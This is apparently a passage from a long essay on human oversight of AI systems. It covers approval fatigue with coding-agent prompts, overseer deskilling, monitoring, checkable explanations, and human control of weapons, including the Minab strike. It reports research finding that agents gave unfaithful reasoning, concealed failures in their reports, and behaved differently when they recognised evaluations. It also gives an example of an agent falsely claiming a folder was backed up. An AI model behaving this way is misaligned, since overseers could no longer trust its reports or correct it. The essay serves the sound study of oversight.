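This is the most direct evidence so far of what Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Safer commands are unlikely to explain the decline, because all of these commands were dangerous. The decline also fits the independent finding in *Habituation at the Gate* that people approved more of AI agents' code as they gained experience.

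The exact figures call for some caution. Anthropic used the results to justify making its automated check the default, and says the check matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Testers may also care less than people guarding their own company's data. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands. Testers caught only 17% even while fresh, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Many of the commands they let through probably didn't look dangerous.

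More prompts would therefore be a poor remedy. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should instead check an agent just before it does something consequential and hard to reverse. They examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on AI agents. Forty clearly showed how the agent used its tools, but only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop it, and only two how to recover from a mistake. The sample favours detailed documents and doesn't show controls that companies keep private. Still, a buyer would often struggle to find out whether an agent pauses before dangerous steps.

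### When people catch errors, and how to find out

People seem to catch errors when they know something that the machine does not. The participants who classified birds were better at the task than the AI and corrected most of its mistakes, while the people forecasting rearrests had nothing useful to add. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, overseers will less often be better at the whole task, but they may still know something decisive that the system does not. The engineer, for example, may write worse code than her agent and still be the only one who knows that a folder matters to the sales department.

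How people direct their attention also matters. Claude Code's users often reject its plans, which are few and describe what the agent is going to do, while testers reviewing a long series of single commands soon blocked almost nothing. The Swedish radiologists had help deciding where to look most closely. In both of Green and Chen's tasks, people made better forecasts when they formed a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Explanations can make people accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right, but Lumbroso cites a 2025 experiment in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

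Finally, the overseer's task needs to match the machine's. The Virginia judges departed from the score partly because they cared about things it left out, and partly because their jobs made one kind of mistake worse for them than the other. An agency should say which of these departures it wants, and if it wants none, it should reconsider keeping a judge in the loop.

None of this evidence separates the effect of having the power to refuse from the effects of other conditions. An experiment could do so by giving groups of engineers the same working power to refuse a coding agent's commands and varying the other conditions. The agents would work on copies of real systems for three months, and one command in 200 would be harmful in a way the researchers knew about. One group would review all 300 commands a day. Another would review only the 20 that an automated check rated riskiest. In both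 groups, half the engineers would see only the command, and half would also see which files it would change. In a final group, the automated check would decide alone.

With 100 engineers in each group and 60 working days, every group would face about 9,000 harmful commands, enough to measure how catch rates change over time. The researchers would also need to count the harmless commands that engineers refuse, and to weight each error by the damage it would have done. The engineers should know that tests will occur but not when. This might make them more careful than usual, but employers could also run unannounced tests and tell staff to expect them. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

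If the engineers who reviewed everything still caught most of the harmful commands in the third month, the driver model would be adequate for this job. If they caught few, but the engineers with fewer prompts and better information caught many, that would show that reviewers need those conditions as well as a button. If the automated check did just as well alone, a company would need another reason to keep a person in the loop, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

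## Can overseers know enough about advanced AI systems?

Overseers can catch an AI system's errors when they have knowledge it lacks, but in some fields AI systems now outperform experts. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that the strongest model scored 39% when the test appeared in late 2023 and roughly 94% in 2026.

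Suppose an expert and a model with these scores answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently. Only the model is right on about 33% of the questions (0.94 × 0.35), and only the expert is right on about 4% (0.65 × 0.06). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the model about nine times in ten. An expert who overrode the model at every disagreement would introduce far more errors than she corrected. To be useful, she would have to recognise the few disagreements in which the model is wrong, and having her own answer is not enough for that.

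Doctors seem to find it hard to benefit from an AI system that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors who could consult it may have distrusted its good advice or prompted it poorly.

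Overseers have epistemic access to a system when they know enough to see when and how to intervene. They do not need all the information the system has. Drivers, for example, can rely on the speedometer and what they see through the windscreen. It is less clear whether anything can give overseers of advanced AI systems the information they need.

### More activity than anyone can follow

To follow an agent's work, an overseer would need to track its written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other parts of the system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this material is dense, arrives quickly and is scattered across components that can change or disappear. Experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts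 save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

Even if overseers read everything, they would not know enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave written reasoning that did not reflect what had driven their actions, and concealed failures in their reports.

Companies therefore often use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and reasoning much faster than a person could, but this helps only if that material is informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

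Developers can also test how a model behaves before release. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. For example, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six OpenAI models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in roughly comparable real work. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. But an overseer needs to know how often a particular agent will ignore a warning on her system, and she can't learn that from a ranking.

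### Explanations that persuade without informing

An overseer who can't follow everything a system does could ask it to explain itself. This helps only if the explanation makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not help people and the AI perform better together.

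Suppose explanations persuade the engineer with the coding agent to approve half of the commands she would otherwise have refused. If the explanations are equally persuasive for harmless and dangerous commands, she refuses half as many of each. She saves time on the harmless commands but also approves dangerous ones she would have refused. She would probably feel better informed, but she would be no better at telling the two apart.

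Explanations from language models had the same effect in the 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, while sources and inconsistencies helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a 2023 study that Lumbroso also cites, explanations improved people's decisions when they gave examples that people could use in their own reasoning. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to a result gave readers nothing they could check, and did not help.

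These results suggest that an explanation is useful when it gives the overseer something to check. If the agent explains only that it is "removing old temporary files", the engineer has just the agent's account, which may be deceptive or mistaken. If the prompt also lists the files and the date of the last backup, she can test that account by opening a file and looking at the backup.

General training in how AI goes wrong seems a poor substitute for such evidence. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's incorrect advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

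### Losing the skill to check

An overseer who can check an explanation today may be unable to do so in a few years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the work that keeps operators skilled and aware of the situation, then leaves them to deal with the rare cases it cannot handle. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

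Medicine offers some of the few direct measurements. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, less often in colonoscopies without AI after they had begun to use AI routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% of these examinations to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the decline. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

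*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that found no such decline. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

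| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. Their results also count against a decline as steep as the earlier study's fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. That fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change, which is just below the trial's 95% confidence intervals of 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for the others.

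However, the two studies measured different growths, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors had not found more polyps with the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported slight evidence of the opposite effect. Doctors who had trained with such software performed better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

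Loss of skill has not been established as a result of working with AI, but the colonoscopy evidence offers little reassurance. The doctors still held the instrument and inspected every bowel themselves while the software marked suspicious spots. An engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent stops doing them, which is much closer to the situation that worried Bainbridge. Neither of the colonoscopy studies that removed the AI tested that kind of delegation.

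One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another difficulty is that people learn from mistakes only if they hear about them. If the engineer approves a bad deletion and nobody needs the file for a year, she learns nothing from it and may even become more confident.

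Careless approval could also affect the next version of the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would give overseers even less information to judge the agent by. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk that follows from how developers train and evaluate systems, and do not report having observed it.

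Practice can help overseers keep their skills. Pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to keep doing the underlying work without AI. The engineer could write her own clean-up scripts one day a month, which would help her recognise a bad command. But practice can only preserve skills that people already have, so it helps much less when a system does something that nobody on the staff could ever do.

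### Checking what one could not have produced

People can often check an answer they could not easily have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works. If more of an AI system's work were like this, its overseers would not need to match its abilities.

Readers can have excellent reason to believe a mathematical theorem even if they could never have found its proof and cannot follow it, because a computer can check the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them came with proof code in Lean, a language precise enough that a program with no insight into the problem can confirm that every step follows from the rules.

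The remaining papers depended more on human readers. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after posting them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign can invalidate an argument that otherwise looks fine. Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day, so the three withdrawals (0.4%) don't establish the collection's error rate.

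When a computer checks a formal proof, a person still has to check that the theorem's formal statement and its definitions express the intended question. The program would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in the middle, but if the wrong sign is in the statement, it may accept a valid proof of something nobody meant to ask. Checking the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands the question.

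A checked proof also gives warrant, or good reason to believe a result is true, but it doesn't necessarily give understanding. Someone who understands the result can also see why it is true, what it depends on and what would change if an assumption changed. A mathematician who knows only that the proof passed the check can safely use the theorem in another proof, but she may not know whether it would hold under a slightly weaker assumption or whether the method would work on a related problem.

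Warrant is enough for many acts of oversight. If the engineer sets her file system to block the deletion of anything without a backup, she knows that no file will be permanently lost, provided the rule and the backups work. She doesn't need to know why the agent tries to delete a particular folder. But the rule protects her only against the failure she thought to specify. The agent could leave every file in place and still spend the night building a feature that no customer wants. To notice that and redirect the agent, she needs some understanding of what it is trying to do and why.

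### Work without an answer key

Much valuable work cannot be checked mechanically, as a formal proof can. One example is judging which proposals for AI safety research are worth pursuing, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied in *TASTE*. They used a language model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of the researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

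Baig and colleagues found that before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure rose to 68%, counting only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which is easier to correct.

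For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best of the AI models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

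AI systems were therefore unreliable assistants for this kind of checking as of August 2026. The experts' 77% agreement was on pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, and they agreed much less on ordinary proposals. The scores also measure researchers' preferences rather than how the projects would have turned out, so an overseer could match the experts perfectly and still choose badly.

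Checking finished research can also take a lot of work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment based on two unpublished AI papers. Frontier agents received each paper's main research questions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and firmly rejected both. The team then spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. Among other things, the agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data.

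The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. They were also unusually well prepared, because they had spent months on the same questions. Few overseers will be that well prepared, and one who was would need the agent less. The agents' own automated reviews had raised many of the reviewers' objections, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An overseer could have learned a good deal about the work's weaknesses from those automated reviews, with much less effort.

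### Recording what would have changed the decision

Reviewers could check more of an agent's work if the agent followed Lumbroso's proposal and recorded, with each consequential choice, a testable condition that would have reversed it. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. When a choice does depend on something, the agent can be wrong about it, and a reviewer can check for that mistake.

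The suggested record has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, how confident the decision-maker is and why, and the condition that would reverse it. When the coding agent proposes to delete the folder that holds the company's customer records, its record might contain:

- **Options:** delete the folder, move it to cheaper storage, or leave it and buy more disk space.
- **Recommendation:** delete it.
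- **Reasons:** the disk is almost full, nobody has opened the files for 90 days, and last night's backup includes them.
- **Confidence:** medium, because nobody has tried restoring this backup.
- **Reversing condition:** if the backup does not include the folder, move it instead.

The engineer needs no special insight into the agent to use the record. She checks the backup, finds that the folder is missing from it and refuses the deletion. The agent's claim that the folder was backed up is false, but she knows from the record exactly what to check, and checking takes perhaps a minute. If she saw only the command, she would have to think of the backup herself.

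People and agents can easily fill in the last part badly. The agent might write, "If this is wrong, restoring the files will take a day," which describes the consequence of a mistake but not what would reveal one. When Lumbroso audited ten such entries from real use, all ten had this fault.

An agent could also invent a plausible condition that had nothing to do with its choice. Lumbroso therefore proposes a two-part test. First, a second reader who sees only the record predicts what the agent would do if some fact changed. Next, the same model does the original task twice from scratch without seeing the record, once with the facts unchanged and once with the new fact. Someone then compares the results with the prediction.

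The engineer's colleague might try two changes on a copy of the system. In the first, the colleague removes the folder from the backup. The record implies that the agent should now move the folder, so if the agent deletes it anyway, the stated condition may not have affected its choice. In the second, the colleague renames the original folder "customers" and changes nothing else. The record implies that this should make no difference, so if the agent now keeps the folder, the original dull name probably influenced its choice, though the record never mentioned it. Random variation or missing context could produce the same results, so the colleague would need to repeat the runs before drawing a conclusion.

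This test closely resembles the tracking condition, but Lumbroso adds a written prediction. A reviewer can therefore check both whether the behaviour depends on the right things and whether people understand what it depends on.

Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case, and the test has limits even in theory. Someone has to decide which choices are consequential, and an agent that classifies a folder as junk may not write a record for deleting it. Reviewers could test only a sample of records. A correct prediction shows only that the record matched the agent's behaviour, not that the recorded reasons were true or good. A model that recognises it is being tested might also behave differently in the second part than it does at work.

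### What each view needs people to know

The four views of control ask different people to know different things, so evidence that satisfies one may be beside the point for another.

| Control as | What someone must know | What would show that they know it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Which action changes the outcome, and whether it still works | Trying the stop button or refusing a harmless command, under working conditions |
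| Responsiveness to reasons | Which facts change the system's behaviour, and where it stops responding to them | Correct predictions of what the system does when those facts change, including in unfamiliar situations |
| The overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions | What the system is doing now, how it tends to fail and what an intervention would achieve | Catching planted errors at the normal workload, without refusing too much that is harmless |
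| Institutional arrangements | How well people and systems perform together, and whether the work can continue without the system | Regular measurements, outside audits and practice at working without the system |

Causal power requires the least knowledge, however advanced the agent is. Responsiveness requires much more, but someone else can supply part of it. For example, a specialist can test how the agent treats files with and without backups, provided that the engineer learns the limits of the specialist's findings.

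The volume of activity and loss of skill are bigger problems for the third view than for the others, because it requires the overseer to have the knowledge while she is deciding. Her employer can test whether she has it by planting known errors, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes.

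Institutions can learn things that no individual overseer could. Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outside researchers evaluated it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A doctor may notice when a warning plainly contradicts the condition of the patient in front of her, but routine use had not revealed the wider problem. Finding it required someone to collect many cases and compare the predictions with what happened.

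Planted errors and collected outcomes both depend on someone eventually knowing the right answer. A company can hide a fabricated result in an agent's research report and see whether the reviewer finds it. It can't plant a poor research direction if its experts disagree about which directions are poor. It might instead have to fund some proposals its reviewers rejected and wait to see how they turn out.

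## Must a person decide at the moment of action?

A missile strike can't be undone, whereas a company that funds a poor research proposal can learn from the result and choose better next time. This is partly why the debate over weapons has gone furthest on whether a human must decide just before each consequential act, or whether rules, limits and planning can give people enough control in advance. The engineer who tests the limits on her file system and then goes home relies on control in advance.

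### A decision about each life

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that every use of lethal force in war requires an "informed and considered human decision" about the lives it would take. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a "near-time decision". The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro defines an autonomous weapon as a system that carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control.

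Asaro thinks the law of war requires judgement as well as correct results, so his argument does not depend on machines making more mistakes than people. If software could tell civilians from soldiers better than any soldier, he would want it to advise the soldier. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example. Under Red Cross guidelines, whether an act counts as direct participation depends on the likely harm, how directly the act causes it and whether the act is meant to support one side. Attackers must also weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and neither has a fixed value. Asaro reads these rules as a duty to deliberate, which a commander can delegate only to someone able to bear responsibility for it.

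In 2012 Asaro wrote that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives. Language models can now make a fair attempt at this. But his moral claim is about who has a duty to deliberate, so better software does not refute it.

Asaro says that a human decision is necessary but not sufficient, and that the person also needs time, training, information and accountability. Examples of people who approve everything therefore don't refute his view. He describes a poorly trained person who must rapidly confirm a stream of targets on a screen, and considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts someone in that position.

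Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired, and Heller expects machines to eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Asaro replies to such arguments that remote operation already takes soldiers out of danger, and that people could still use a superior machine as an adviser. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, however, people advised by a better AI system usually did worse than the system alone, which seems to weaken the second reply. If the same were true in war, keeping the human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Asaro would insist on human review anyway, but this would be hard to defend if the difference were large.

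### A decision about a type, a place and a time

*NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) looks at what happens before anyone fires. In six phases, officers analyse the commander's goals, develop and validate targets, compare the available capabilities, assign one, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. Validation includes checking the intelligence about a target and assessing whether an attack on it would be lawful.

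At some point in the fifth phase, people lose the ability to influence the direct violent effects. Snipers reach this point when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform programmed to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area, it comes at launch, possibly hours before the platform fires. Roorda locates control in the human decision to let events pass this point. Whoever makes that decision must know the current situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what might change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the mission require. They should postpone or cancel the attack unless this knowledge convinces them that the effects will be acceptable.

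Roorda therefore also requires a human decision before anything irreversible happens. Asaro wants that decision to be about the particular people targeted, while Roorda would accept a decision to attack whatever fits a description, such as tanks of a certain type in one valley before dusk.

On Roorda's view, a weapon doesn't have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians, because the law requires lawful results however an army achieves them. Planners can use a crude weapon where there are no civilians, or restrict the targets, the area or the length of the mission.

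An invented example shows how much a time limit can do. Suppose the tank-hunting platform mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a tank, and these vehicles enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/10).

This is about 10% for a one-hour mission and 91% for a 24-hour mission. A commander might reasonably approve the first and refuse the second, although the weapon is the same. But the calculation works only if someone knows how often the vehicles come and that the weapon confuses them with tanks. Roorda points out that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they find it harder to predict.

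Asaro's position requires a definition of one use of force. An artillery officer may be unable to see the people being fired on, and a single order can kill many of them. The best answer seems to be that the officer chooses a place and can try to find out who is there now, whereas the commander of the tank-hunter chooses a description and leaves the machine to determine what fits it.

Roorda's position is harder to defend for targets that appear unexpectedly. NATO's process requires officers to collect more information about such a target and nominate it before an attack, but a platform searching for targets on its own would skip this step. Roorda can reply that planners could limit missions to areas where such targets are unlikely. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also find planning inadequate for targets of opportunity, though they think a single rule for every weapon would be too strict.

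### Two replies from the responsiveness account

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's claim that a person must always decide near the time of action, since tracking and tracing can both hold when nobody is operating the system. But they agreed with the critics about the robots of 2018, which might have to distinguish civilians from civilians who only appeared to be taking part in armed resistance.

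This only partly answers Asaro. His claim is also about what a soldier owes the people a weapon may kill, and an army could keep the weapon under control and still fail in that duty.

They agree with Roorda that control can work through planning, and that military rules and roles help make commanders responsible. But they think he is too quick to assume existing procedures will be enough for future weapons, because following a procedure does not ensure that a commander meets the tracing condition. They also warn that the advantages of speed may influence how much human judgement an army considers acceptable.

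### Approval in twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence officers said had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike. According to the officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, although they knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten. Human Rights Watch later warned that Israel's digital targeting tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

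The officers described what they did and the military described its rules, so both accounts of the checking could be true. Neither published measurements of how long approvals took.

If the officers' account is right, more time alone would not have fixed the problem. Checking that a target is a man can catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but a civilian man would pass the check whether it took twenty seconds or twenty minutes.

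### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters, especially at Bloomberg. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the US has denied this.

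The accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating the two, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

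US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help choose targets. Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike and proposed munitions and angles of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It therefore contributed to several of the planning phases in which Roorda expects people to exercise control.

Sources disagree about how far this contributed to the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blamed people. No published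 evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* summarises a different account of the warnings, given by CNN's sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency". If so, the staff had been warned, at least in general terms.

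Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be true. Software can work as its maker promised and still lead users to drop a check because they think the software does it. Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that software could have helped, but doesn't show that the company had been obliged to provide it.

Officials also blamed the pace of the campaign. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Careful approval was still possible at that pace, because half an hour of checking for each target would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Planners could also have checked fixed buildings in the weeks before the war. Instead, according to the officials, the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*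 (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Both Asaro and Roorda could say that the US military did not meet their conditions. Someone looking at a seven-year-old image just before the strike would have seen no school, so a decision at that point would have helped only if it came with recent information. Proper validation during planning would probably have removed the school from the target list. The strike is better evidence against the weaker view that a final approval or a written procedure is enough to show control.

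### What "a human makes the final decision" settles

Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, helped to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

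If these statements are true, they settle most of the question on the causal view, because somebody could have prevented the missile launch by refusing.

They settle very little on the responsiveness view. The site had become a school, but the system of people and software still attacked it, so the decision did not track the most important fact. Tracing is also doubtful. If staff expected Maven to catch old data while Palantir considered that the government's job, then possibly nobody both understood the gap and accepted responsibility for it.

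To judge the person who approved the strike, one would need to know what they saw, how old the images were and whether there was time to ask for new ones. On the institutional view, the more important decisions came earlier, when people left two databases unconnected, cut staff and let old intelligence go unchecked. Amodei may be right about who makes the final decision, but whoever made it at Minab had to work with all of these existing problems.

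### What US policy and the UN talks ask for

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept this wording. It does not require a separate decision about each target, and "appropriate" lets the level of judgement vary with the situation. This is much closer to Roorda's view that humans can exercise control by planning an attack before the weapon is activated than to Asaro's view that a human must make each decision to kill.

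The directive covers weapons, whereas Maven helps people find and choose targets. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) identifies a regulatory gap for AI used to develop targets and notes that the United States has not expressly adopted a general standard for AI in targeting. US policy is stricter about nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions about using these weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks such language is too vague because it sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. He proposes that the Pentagon require meaningful human control, secured by various means at different stages.

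International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not produced a binding rule. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they left its legal status open. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

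The wording under discussion is also compatible with both positions. A draft that government experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could mean approving each strike for one weapon and limiting the time and area of use for another. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It also insists that nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Its proposal is close to Asaro's position on weapons that target people, but could allow control through planned limits for weapons aimed at objects.

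### Evidence that would favour either side

Asaro would reject letting a machine decide to kill no matter how few errors it made, so no error rate could refute him. Evidence can, however, show whether control exercised before the moment of action keeps attacks lawful and consistent with commanders' intentions.

People cannot practically approve each action when approval takes longer than the danger allows. A missile detected 15 kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres a second will arrive in 50 seconds. If the ship's defences need 20 seconds to work, the crew has 30 seconds to decide. At three times that speed, the missile arrives in about 17 seconds, so the defences must already be acting within limits that someone set earlier. Asaro himself thought negotiators could debate exemptions for missile defences. Lack of time does not excuse skipping approval for an attack on a building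 that has stood in the same place for years, unless an army can show that it would lose something important by waiting.

Even a low error rate produces many errors when there are many targets. If one strike in 500 hits the wrong place, 1,000 strikes produce two errors. At one strike per target, the 13,000 targets that O'Connor reports for the first month in Iran would produce 26. An army could test its reviewers in an exercise by planting outdated records, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and giving them twenty seconds, five minutes or half an hour for each target. If they caught many more errors with more time, that would support a near-time decision and show how many staff it would need. If they missed the clinic even with half an hour, but found it once they received a recent image, the army should first improve the information it prepares for them.

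Roorda's approach depends most on predictability. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) describes the concern that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision and its consequences. To measure this, commanders could write down before a trial what a weapon will and won't attack. Testers would then change the area without telling them, perhaps by bringing in lorries that resemble missile launchers. If the predictions held up, the commanders would have known enough at launch. If the predictions got worse with every hour after launch, the army would have to shorten its missions or give the decision back to someone who could see the target.
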